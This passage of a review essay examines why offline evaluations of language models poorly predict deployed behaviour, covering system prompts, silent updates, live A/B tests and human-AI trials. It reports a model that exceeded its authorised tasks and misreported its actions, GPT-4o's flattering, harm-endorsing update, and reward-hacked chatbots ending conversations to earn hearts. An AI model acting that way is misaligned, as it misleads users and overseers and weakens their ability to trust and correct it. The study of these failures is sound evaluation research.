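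A developer who chose among these models on the plain prompt would have picked Llama, but with the verification prompt, Llama scored much lower than Claude. This example makes the strongest case for testing a model with the system prompt that users will get. It also undermines Vishwarupe and colleagues' proposed rule that evidence from a lower level sets an upper bound on what a deployed system will do, because Claude scored far higher with the verification prompt than without it.

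The data support a narrower claim than the one in the title, namely that the effect of a system prompt can differ a lot between models, and each average comes from only 12 transcripts. They don't show how badly model-level scores predict behaviour in real products, which would take many models and deployments to measure. No users took part, so nobody knows whether Claude's added caveats helped anyone catch a mistake. The verification prompt also asked for almost exactly what the coders were scoring, so the study is partly a test of following instructions.

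GPT-4o's flat result is also a bit puzzling. In an example conversation elsewhere in the paper, which was not part of the blinded test, GPT-4o states its confidence, its assumptions and ways to check the answer, as the verification prompt requires. Small differences in how the researchers applied the prompt may therefore matter, and a replication with more questions would be worthwhile.

### Filters, routers and silent updates

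Users who request the same named model may reach different systems. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, note that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists other settings that honest hosts choose, usually without documenting them, including the sampling temperature, repetition penalties and a default system prompt.

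The differences can be large enough for outsiders to detect. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit in which a third of the services offering Llama models deviated from the reference weights. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), eight responses were enough to distinguish two hosts that declared different precisions for the same Qwen model. The hosts may also have differed in other settings, so precision isn't necessarily the cause. A detectable difference in wording also doesn't mean one host's answers are worse.

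*The name is not the model* (2026) compared two routes to the same Gemini model name by sending both the same 100 harmful requests at the same time, with the same system prompt and sampling settings. A panel of eleven language models judged that the system complied with 57% of the requests through one route and 12% through the other. The routes differed almost entirely on moderately harmful requests, and the system refused most of the worst ones through both.

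The rate on one route also fell from 57% to 19% over twelve days, by a simpler automatic measure, while the version name stayed the same. With 100 requests, sampling error is about 10 points either way, so chance can't plausibly explain the drop.

The cause is unknown. Switching off the provider's documented content filters made almost no difference, and the author thinks a hidden prompt or policy layer is more likely than different weights. The study covers one model name and one intermediary, and it used a system prompt designed to encourage compliance, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. But it shows that a safety result for a named model may not hold for another system with the same name.

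Routing between models has a simpler effect on averages. If a router sends a share s of requests to a second model, the overall rate of bad responses is

(1 − s) · p₁ + s · p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' rates on the requests each of them receives. With rates of 2% and 10% and a fifth of requests going to the second model, users see 3.6%, almost twice what tests of the first model would suggest. No provider that Abraham and Bucknall studied discloses in its API responses which route a request took, so an outsider can't do this calculation for a real product.

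Updates after release can also make test results outdated. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek's model name "deepseek-chat" had stayed the same for nineteen months while the system behind it went through ten releases, so an old test result for "deepseek-chat" would no longer describe the current model. DeepSeek documented those releases, so they were not what Abraham and Bucknall call silent updates, which are changes that materially affect behaviour without public disclosure.

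Testing more thoroughly before an update doesn't solve this. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* proves that tests of a model's visible responses cannot guarantee that it will stay aligned after an update. Two models can give the same answers in every test and still have different weights, so the same further training can change them differently. The proof doesn't establish how often an ordinary update causes harm.

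### What system cards identify

Developers publish their safety test results in system cards, documents that accompany a release. Abraham and Bucknall checked whether outsiders could match the tested model to the one nine providers were serving.

| What the provider makes public | Providers |
|---|---|
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Which fixed version a general model name currently refers to | 2 of 9 |
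| A safety report that names a fixed version users can call | 1 of 9 |
| A way to verify that the served system is the one tested | 0 of 9 |

Anthropic, the only provider in the third row, meets the standard only in part. According to its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the evaluations used the final released snapshot, but some results for dangerous capabilities are the highest score across several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but it doesn't describe the model that users get. OpenAI's GPT-5 card refers to "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't specify which of the dated versions in the API OpenAI tested.

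The models behind the chat products are even harder to identify. None of the seven providers that run both a chatbot and an API discloses which dated version the chatbot uses. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed 13 developers and hosts and found none whose public documents link an evaluation all the way to the served system.

A single person scored the providers in *Silent Updates*, and the second author checked the evidence. Missing disclosure is not evidence of a mismatch, since a provider may well serve exactly what it tested. But disclosure is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate gives each deployment an identifier computed from its contents, so an evaluator can later confirm that nothing in it has changed. An identifier for the weights alone would be less useful, because it would not reflect a new system prompt or filter.

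### Testing the release candidate: GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer can avoid some of these problems by testing the version it intends to release and holding it back if it does badly. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. In OpenAI's own testing, the model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking back, and it did not always accurately disclose what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

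The candidate had also improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. A developer who measured only completed tasks could have counted the extra persistence as a gain, even when the model finished a task by doing something the user hadn't allowed.

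Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original Wall Street Journal report did not name them. The size of the decline is not public either, and OpenAI has not said whether reward model scores or tests of earlier checkpoints gave any warning. If they did, these cheaper tests might have caught the problem months earlier. Good results throughout would be strong evidence against relying on them.

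## Live product tests and incident reports

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own internal tests. A developer can also test a candidate on a small share of its users before releasing it to everyone. In a live A/B test, the company randomly assigns users to the current system or the new one and compares how the two groups behave. The groups are otherwise alike on average, so a difference too large for chance must come from the system.

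Live product tests and incident reports provide the most direct evidence about a released system, because people bring their own questions and use the complete system, including its interface, which can matter as much as the model. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), Microsoft's engineers kept the model fixed and changed only the code editor so that it stopped showing suggestions the programmer had already ignored. Dismissed suggestions per user fell by 22.4%. A separate test of a new model, combined with other changes to the editor, lowered them by only 10.1%.

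### What the tests count

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta tests the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each group usually gets 10% of the traffic for a week. The team then compares two measures. Engagement breadth is the share of days on which a user is active, averaged over all users in the group. Engagement depth is the total activity per user, such as messages sent, averaged over those who were active at all. The lift is

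100 · (average with the new model / average with the old model − 1)

Depth can mislead because it leaves out inactive users. Suppose each group has 100 people. With the old model, 50 of them send 10 messages each. With the new model, 50 still send 10 each, and another 10, who would have been inactive with the old model, send 2 each. Depth falls 13%, from 10 to 8.7 messages per active user, although the new model led nobody to send fewer messages. Random assignment makes the whole groups comparable, but not necessarily the active users within them.

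Message counts and thumbs-up ratings don't directly measure benefit to users. People may send more messages because a conversation helps them, or because earlier answers were wrong. Users usually click thumbs-up before acting on the answer, a weakness shared by votes on Chatbot Arena. Copilot's engineers also measured how much suggested code programmers accepted and kept, which is closer to usefulness. In the test where dismissals fell by 10.1%, the amount of kept code didn't change significantly, and the estimates were slightly negative. The fall in dismissals wasn't statistically significant either, once the engineers corrected for the number of measures they had checked.

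Users also change what they ask when the model changes. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that offline benchmarks and A/B tests therefore estimate different quantities. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of the old and new models' answers to a prompt. The live difference is then the sum of two parts:

(average of q₁ − q₀ over the old prompts) + (average of q₁ over the new prompts − average of q₁ over the old prompts)

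An offline test on old prompts measures how much better a new model does the same jobs, but not the effect of users changing the jobs they give it. If a better coding model encourages people to give it harder jobs, that second effect is negative. The live success rate may then stay flat even though the new model does every job better, so it understates the benefit. The paper derives a condition under which both kinds of test must rank two models the same way, and a company can approximate the condition's terms from offline and historical data. Unless the company has good reason to think the condition holds, it needs the live test.

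### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A live test can also favour a model that is worse for its users. OpenAI published two accounts of such a case. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short and attributes the problem to an excessive focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), describes the launch process.

OpenAI usually tests many small training changes separately, then combines them in one update. This update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of its changes added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but according to OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement).

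Testing each new signal separately could miss a problem that appears only when they are combined. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer one point below a frank one, and each of two new signals scores it 0.6 points above. The frank answer still scores 0.4 points higher overall if either new signal is added alone, but the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher if both are added. OpenAI has not published how it weighted the signals, so these numbers are only illustrative.

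The combined model did well in offline evaluations, and users who tried it in OpenAI's small A/B test seemed to like it. Such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy. It weighed the testers' concerns against the good evaluation and A/B results, and decided to launch the model.

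The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. The company changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The updated model had flattered users and had also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* likewise describes it as endorsing harmful ideas.

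The clearest failure was at the last step between reward model accuracy and user benefit. The individual changes improved on their own measures, the combined model passed its tests, and early user reactions were good. The A/B test was a poor check on this reward because it counted thumbs-up clicks, which training had also rewarded, so a model that had learned to win clicks by flattery would do well on both.

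OpenAI changed its launch process in response. Behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch even when the A/B results look good. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. In its first account, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when it collects and uses feedback.

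The order of events is well documented, but the cause is less certain. OpenAI has not published the size of the A/B test or the rate of sycophancy before and after the update. Neither account describes retraining the model with one change removed at a time, so nobody outside the company can say how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

### A reward model trained on hearts

Meta had tried a similar reward signal and published the numbers in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. The reward model, which predicts Love reactions (hearts), closely tracked live results across ten versions of the assistant, none of which had been trained directly on hearts. The researchers then trained policies to earn hearts.

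Hearts are rare, appearing on about 0.1% of messages. The team chose them partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. When the share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of returning were 8% higher. Satisfied people may both give more hearts and return more often, so this doesn't show that a model that gets more hearts will keep more users.

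The team trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same helpfulness and safety rewards, changing only the weight on the heart reward. They then assigned users to the three versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the heart reward model | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
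| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average score from the helpfulness reward model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The heart reward model correctly predicted the order of the live results, even for policies trained to exploit it. But that training also lowered the helpfulness score. The researchers describe the losses as 4% and 16%, although percentages mean little on a Bradley-Terry scale. The larger drop, 0.25 points, corresponds to annotators preferring the original model about 56% of the time.

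The policy with the highest weight also began to say goodbye too early, even to a user who had only typed "ok", because people often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation. Both heart-trained policies asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

But farewells explain little of the 28% gain. Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to earn a heart, so an extra 2.1% of responses containing the word would raise the rate of hearts by only about 2%. Most of the rest probably came from the warmer tone that the researchers noticed. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones, so a rise in its score is not evidence that responses became more accurate.

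The 9.7% result is also less secure than it looks. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 18.7%, but the calculation treats every prompt as independent, while the team had assigned whole users. One enthusiastic user can give many hearts. If each user sends m prompts and reactions from the same user have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

With 10 prompts per user and a correlation of just 0.05, the interval would include zero. The 28% result would easily survive that correction.

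In the experiments with simulated judges, overoptimization showed up as a falling gold score. Here the proxy and the live measure rose together, and the damage appeared only in other measures. A developer who tracked only hearts, both offline and live, would have released the policy that kept saying goodbye.

Nie and colleagues found similar problems with reward models that predict thumbs-up clicks. Users often skip the button when the model asks a clarifying question and click it after the final answer, so the reward model learns to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. Users also click at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common. Some topics attract more clicks than others, which lets the reward model score the topic instead of the answer. The team did not train policies directly against these models and used them only to help select fine-tuning examples.

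### Offline and live results for eight production models

The best published comparison of offline and live results covers Meta's character models. Nie and colleagues built fifteen versions, starting from Llama 3.1, and launched the last eight between August 2024 and March 2025. Their main reward came from a reward model trained on annotators' preferences. Before each launch, they calculated a win rate, the share of prompts on which the reward model scored the new version's response higher than the old one's. The table gives win rates on two sets of prompts, followed by the live lifts in percent. An asterisk marks a lift whose 95% interval excludes zero.

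| Version | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts | Breadth lift | Depth lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 52.2 | 49.7 | −0.4 | +3.5 |
| V9 | 53.6 | 59.4 | +1.7* | +1.4 |
| V10 | 63.7 | 65.8 | +2.1* | +3.8* |
| V11 | 66.5 | 63.7 | +4.5* | +18.2* |
| V12 | 70.7 | 43.7 | +0.1 | −2.9* |
| V13 | 58.8 | 57.3 | +2.1* | +19.4* |
| V14 | 68.1 | 57.3 | +8.8* | +11.2* |
| V15 | 55.7 | 50.3 | +0.4 | +5.0* |

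The reward model scored all eight versions above their predecessors on user prompts, but only four significantly raised both live measures, breadth and depth. The paper's introduction reports gains in both measures for seven of the eight, but its results show this for only six, even counting gains too small to be significant. The other two are V8, whose breadth fell slightly, and V12, whose depth fell.

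V12 is the clearest live failure. It had the highest win rate on user prompts of any version, yet its users sent fewer messages. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overoptimization and now aim to keep win rates below 65%. They write that later versions stayed within this limit, but V14 reached 68.1% and had the largest breadth gain of any version. V11, at 66.5%, also did very well. The limit would have stopped V12, but also V11 and V14, two of the best launches. A better warning was the 27-point gap between V12's two win rates, which was more than twice the gap for any other version. A rule based on one failure needs further testing, though.

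Across the eight launches, the win rate on user prompts correlates at 0.50 with the breadth lift and 0.11 with the depth lift. With eight points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be distinguishable from zero, so the full set provides little evidence of a relationship. Leaving out V12 raises the correlations to 0.85 and 0.55, but it also removes the kind of result that a developer most needs to predict.

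Some of the live gains had little to do with the reward model. V9 introduced image generation, and in a test, that feature raised breadth by 1.7%, which was V9's entire gain. Tests that changed one part of training are better evidence about a single stage. From the same starting checkpoint, reinforcement learning on prompts from the latest model's users gave 10.6% more depth than training on prompts from earlier versions. Replacing online DPO with GRPO raised breadth by 1.5%. Both results are evidence that changing one training stage can affect users' behaviour, at least for a week.

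Reward model accuracy would have been a poor predictor of how these launches performed. A reward model trained on data up to October 2024 ranked only 51% of November's interactive-chat pairs correctly, which is close to chance. Yet the two largest depth gains occurred in launches around that time.

Noisy labels are probably part of the explanation. In a separate experiment, three annotators labelled each pair. Training raised a reward model's accuracy from 59.0% to at most 60.2% when measured against one randomly chosen annotator's label, and from 66.8% to about 71% on pairs where all three annotators agreed. A test set with one label per pair can therefore hide most of a real improvement.

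### Conversation length and retention

Meta's tests lasted a week, so they don't show whether an early live measure predicts a later one. The best published comparison, and one of the oldest, is *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). It describes a chatbot that used best-of-N sampling with a small reward model, live on Chai, an app for chatting with fictional characters and companions.

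A live test compared three versions of the product, each with a different reward model, with a version that had none. The first reward model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, the second whether the user would accept the response without asking for another, and the third whether both would happen. Each version had its own group of new users for thirty days. The paper gives a group size of at least 10,000 for tests of this kind.

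| What the reward model predicts | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another response | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that increased conversation length the most improved retention the least. The reported margins of error on the retention figures are about 4.5 points each, so this reversal is probably not noise. Irvine and colleagues normally ran the thirty-day test only on systems that had set a new record for conversation length. That rule would have excluded the second reward model, whose retention gain was twice that of the first.

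These results come from one app and a chatbot that is weak by current standards, and the paper still has placeholders where some figures should be. The same team found that one second of added delay shortened conversations by 3%, so the time spent generating extra responses can reduce the gain from choosing among them. Retention measures habit, and a companion app can be hard to leave for reasons that don't help the user.

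### Predicting the live test

Companies can run only a few live tests at a time, so they want an offline score that predicts the result. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published check of such a score. The check covers 489 comparisons between a candidate and the current system, from 27 live experiments on an assistant at Meta.

The method first has each candidate answer 4,832 fixed prompts taken from past conversations. A classifier then estimates how likely the user would be to return within six hours. Finally, a calibration formula fitted to earlier experiments converts the difference in scores into a predicted change in engagement over seven days.

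The team judged the predictions by F1, which is

2C / (P + O)

where P is the number of clear changes predicted, O is the number of significant changes in the live tests, and C is the number of predictions that matched. If the score predicts 50 changes, 50 occur and 40 match, F1 is 80%.

The calibrated score reached 81.1% on 113 comparisons from eight experiments that ran after the team had finalized the formula. It never predicted a significant change in the wrong direction. The raw classifier reached 34.3% and got the direction wrong 31 times. It had reached 75.8% on an earlier set of comparisons, which included data used in development. A score can evidently stop agreeing with live results, and the developer would find out only by continuing to run live tests.

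The 113 comparisons come from only eight experiments, and they are not independent because candidates in the same experiment share a control group. Li and colleagues made every prediction before the experiment ran but chose their analysis afterwards. Agreement was strongest when the candidate and the current system came from different capability tiers and more modest when they came from the same tier, which fits the range restriction seen with reward model benchmarks. The predictions were all about engagement, so a model that flatters users could still do well.

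### Which results get published

Other developers mostly report single successes. RedNote, a Chinese social media company, compared a search model trained with a learned reward against its SFT version. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) reports gains on all the main engagement measures. The comparison is useful because the baseline was the earlier training stage. *PageLLM* (2025) describes a much larger test, with more than 10 million users of a shopping site, in which the value of sales rose by 0.44%. But the control group had the site's old ranking system, so the test can't separate the effect of the reward from that of using a language model at all.

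Reports like these can't show how often offline gains fail live. If 40 teams each tested a change that did nothing, about one would see a statistically significant improvement by chance, and that team would have the best reason to publish. Nearly all of this evidence also comes from companies reporting on their own products, and outsiders can't repeat the tests because they have no access to the users. Three of the most detailed reports come from Meta, and two of those are about warmth and social chat more than practical help.

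Companies disclose failures under narrower conditions than successes. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update after hundreds of millions of people had access to it. Meta disclosed V12 as one setback in a series that mostly succeeded. Even the count of four clear successes in eight covers only models that Meta launched. Nie and colleagues say they also A/B tested promising changes to the training recipe, but they report only a few of those tests, all successful.

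## Trials of people doing tasks with a model

Live product tests mostly measure engagement, which can rise without benefiting users. A trial with set tasks can measure the benefit more directly, because the researchers know the right answers or can time the work. Three scores matter in such a trial: the model's score on its own, people's score without the model, and people's score with it. Benchmarks report only the model's own score, but the benefit to users is the difference between people's scores with and without the model.

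### How much of a model's lead reaches its users

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having a medical problem, such as a sudden severe headache. Each responded to up to two of ten scenarios written by doctors, choosing a course of action on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance and naming the conditions that influenced their choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted health website. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, with no participant involved.

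| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one when talking to a user | Chose the right action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using the models did much worse than the models alone. Whichever model they used, they named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

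GPT-4o's 16-point lead over Llama 3 in choosing the right action disappeared when people did the task with the models' help. Judging by the reported test statistics, all three groups that used a model scored within about two points of the control group. With 600 responses per group, the trial could have detected a difference of about six points, well below the original 16-point lead.

The drop in naming conditions is larger but harder to interpret. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favours long answers. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, and the models may have listed more. The choice of action is a fairer comparison because it allowed only one answer. On that measure, participants scored roughly 12 points or more below the models' average of 56.3%.

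*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) also found that a lead shrank. It used 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. In the main study, 650 online workers each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and earned a bonus for every correct answer. Some tried each question themselves before opening the chat, and others started with the chat.

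On its own, GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama. When people used the models, the gap was 9 points among those who went straight to the chat and 5 points among those who tried the question first.

Some of this shrinkage occurs because a better model adds less when people already know the answer, not because of poor communication. Suppose people can answer half the questions correctly unaided, keep those answers and copy the model on the rest. If the 25-point gap between the models is the same on both halves, the gap between their users will be 12.5 points. Either way, the developer's improvement helps users less than the benchmark suggests.

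The chatbots did help. Among people who answered a question before consulting the chatbot, using it corrected 54% of their wrong answers and made 10% of their right answers wrong. On math questions, people using GPT-4o did significantly better than people working alone, but significantly worse than GPT-4o alone.

Across individual questions, the model's accuracy had a correlation of about 0.45 with the accuracy of the people using it (an R-squared of 0.2). If users had been exactly as accurate as the model on each question, the correlation would have been about 0.9, because sampling noise would have kept it below 1. The model's accuracy had a weaker correlation, about 0.26, with how much users improved over working alone. These correlations measure how well the model's scores predict which questions users will get right, not how well a benchmark ranks models, which would require testing many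 more than two models.

When Chang and colleagues made the models answer with a single letter, as many leaderboards do, the models' accuracy differed from their users' accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. The difference fell to 10 points when the models could answer freely, which is a more realistic test.

### An earlier trial with programmers

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether better coding models make people faster. They gave 243 programmers, mostly students, 35 minutes to complete as many short tasks as possible. Some worked without a model, and the others used one of seven models through either autocomplete or chat.

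Better models generally saved people more time. People without a model averaged 400 seconds per task. Tasks took 78 seconds less with GPT-3.5, 64 seconds less with CodeLlama-34B, and 10 seconds more with the smaller CodeLlama-7B, but only the GPT-3.5 difference is statistically significant. No model significantly increased the number of tasks people completed.

Mozannar and colleagues argue that the time saved is not proportional to the benchmark gains. The chat version of CodeLlama-34B scored 19% higher than the 7B version on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and people using it were 23% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34B, but its users were only 8% faster. This is weak evidence of diminishing returns, because the 95% intervals run from 3% to 39% for the first speed-up and from −11% to 25% for the second. GPT-4o brought no significant further gain, but the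 researchers added that group later, without random assignment.

People with a model were about 26% faster at manipulating data but 11% slower on algorithmic problems, which came from the HumanEval benchmark. The researchers call this evidence suggestive. If it holds up, a model's benchmark score may be a poor guide to how much it helps people, even on problems from that benchmark.

### What goes wrong between the model and the user

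The medical trial shows roughly where the benefit was lost. The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had the whole scenario, but mentioned one in about 69% of conversations with participants. Participants then included one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. The rate therefore fell by about 26 percentage points before the model suggested a relevant condition, and by at least 34 points afterwards.

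The early loss came partly from users leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, and in 16 of them the user's first message gave only part of what the model needed. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. One user whose scenario described gallstones never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

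The models made mistakes of their own. Two people described the same dangerous headache to GPT-4o, with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that it came on suddenly. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would normally ask about such details instead of relying on the patient to know they matter.

Missing information was also the main problem in ChatBench. More than 300 conversations ended in a wrong answer even though GPT-4o, tested alone, had answered the question correctly in all 50 attempts. GPT-4o gave the user the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations, so people ignoring good advice can explain only about a third of the failures. It gave no clear answer in 43% and a wrong one in 21%. In 69% of the conversations, the user's first real message did not closely copy the question, and often it asked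 a related question that left out an essential detail. Another copy of GPT-4o classified the conversations, so these shares are approximate.

In the medical trial, more than half of the loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The type of task may explain the difference. A mathematics problem has one answer, which the user can copy. In the medical conversations, the model suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions, of which only 34.0% were correct, and the user had to choose among them. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so people were only slightly better than chance at choosing the correct suggestions.

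People's trust was partly related to correctness. Participants in the medical trial were more confident in their choice of action when it was right. But those who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, although their own decisions had been no better than the control group's. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

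People also corrected models. Users of the small Llama model in ChatBench were more accurate than the model alone on 44% of questions and less accurate on 39%. On questions that a model almost never answered correctly when tested alone, some users reached the right answer. In nearly half of those cases the model had given it to them, apparently partly because of how they asked.

### Ratings, exam questions and simulated users

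Trials are slow, so developers would like a quicker measure that predicts their results. User ratings are the easiest to collect, but they predicted poorly in the programming trial. Participants rated CodeLlama-34B as less helpful than CodeLlama-7B, even though it saved them more time. They complained that the larger model's suggestions missed the context, and its chat replies took about 10 seconds, twice as long as the other models'. Participants also accepted only 5% of its autocomplete suggestions, compared with 9% of CodeLlama-7B's, but this difference was not statistically significant, and three autocomplete models are too few to establish a general rule. A better sign was whether accepted code was still in the program up to a minute later, which happened less often with CodeLlama-7B than with either of the better models.

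In the medical trial, the models' accuracy on exam questions was also largely unrelated to users' results. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. In several cases, models scored above 80% on these questions while people using them scored below 20% in the trial.

They also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which played the patient and talked to each of the three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their choices of action were also unnaturally consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they were right in all ten attempts or wrong in all ten. The simulated patients' scores on each scenario weakly predicted how well real people chose an action, and did not predict how well they named conditions.

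Chang and colleagues improved the simulator by fine-tuning GPT-4o on real conversations to imitate their participants. On new questions, the correlation between simulated and real users' accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.63 for users of GPT-4o and from 0.39 to 0.65 for users of Llama. But Llama's accuracy on its own already correlated at 0.61 with its users' accuracy, so the simulator added very little for that model. The training conversations also came from the same two models, so these results don't show whether the simulator works for a model that wasn't in its training data, which a developer would want to know.

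### The Penda Health clinics

The strongest evidence of a benefit in practice comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, provide most of the care there. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. The tool shows a green tick if it has no concerns, a yellow bell if it has advice, or a red alert that the clinician must read before continuing.

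Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of its clinicians in 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Later, 108 doctors who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians with the tool.

| Type of error | First month | Main period |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
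| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

In the main period, the reduction in treatment errors amounts to about 7 fewer visits with an error per 100.

Among Penda clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. It stayed at about 40% in the other group, for whom the software ran without showing its alerts. Penda used GPT-4o throughout, so better weights don't explain the improvement after the first month. During that month, the team reduced false alarms and brought the average response time below three seconds. It then coached clinicians and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues.

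This is good but not conclusive evidence that the way a clinic introduces a model can matter a great deal. Penda didn't randomise the coaching or the faster software, and the improvement in treatment between the two periods falls just short of statistical significance.

Speed also affected the choice of model. According to OpenAI, its later reasoning model o3 performed twice as well as GPT-4o on HealthBench, a test of health conversations. Stronger models were not available to Penda when the study began, but Korom and colleagues say that fast responses mattered more than the advantages of a reasoning model. Early testing had shown that clinicians found it awkward to change a plan after explaining it to a patient, so a model with better answers could be less useful if they came too late.

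The size of the benefit is uncertain. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The doctors who rated the care saw only the written records, and a tool that points out missing notes may improve the records more than the care. When language models rated the same kind of records, the estimated fall in treatment errors was 19% to 22%, compared with 13% when doctors rated them. On follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the tool group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better. The difference was not significant, and fewer than 40% of patients answered.

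*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether the tool helped patients. The trial ran in 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025, with 103 clinical officers randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of 4,693 patients in the tool group and 2.0% of 4,654 in the control group.

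After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% interval: 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because patients were unevenly spread across clinics; one supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group but only 9% of those in the control group. An estimate that depends so much on the adjustment is not strong evidence of a benefit, but the trial doesn't rule one out. Treatment failure was so rare that even a useful tool could prevent few cases, and simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in rare outcomes would take more than 100,000 patients.

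The quality of records did improve again. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that experts would consider the treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high with the tool. Two studies in the same clinics therefore found better decisions in the records, but neither established that patients recovered better.

Clinicians also did not follow all of the tool's advice. Experts who reviewed 1,000 red alerts for Agweyu and colleagues rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice justified in only 28.4% of cases. The trial added no incentives to use the tool.

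### The missing comparison

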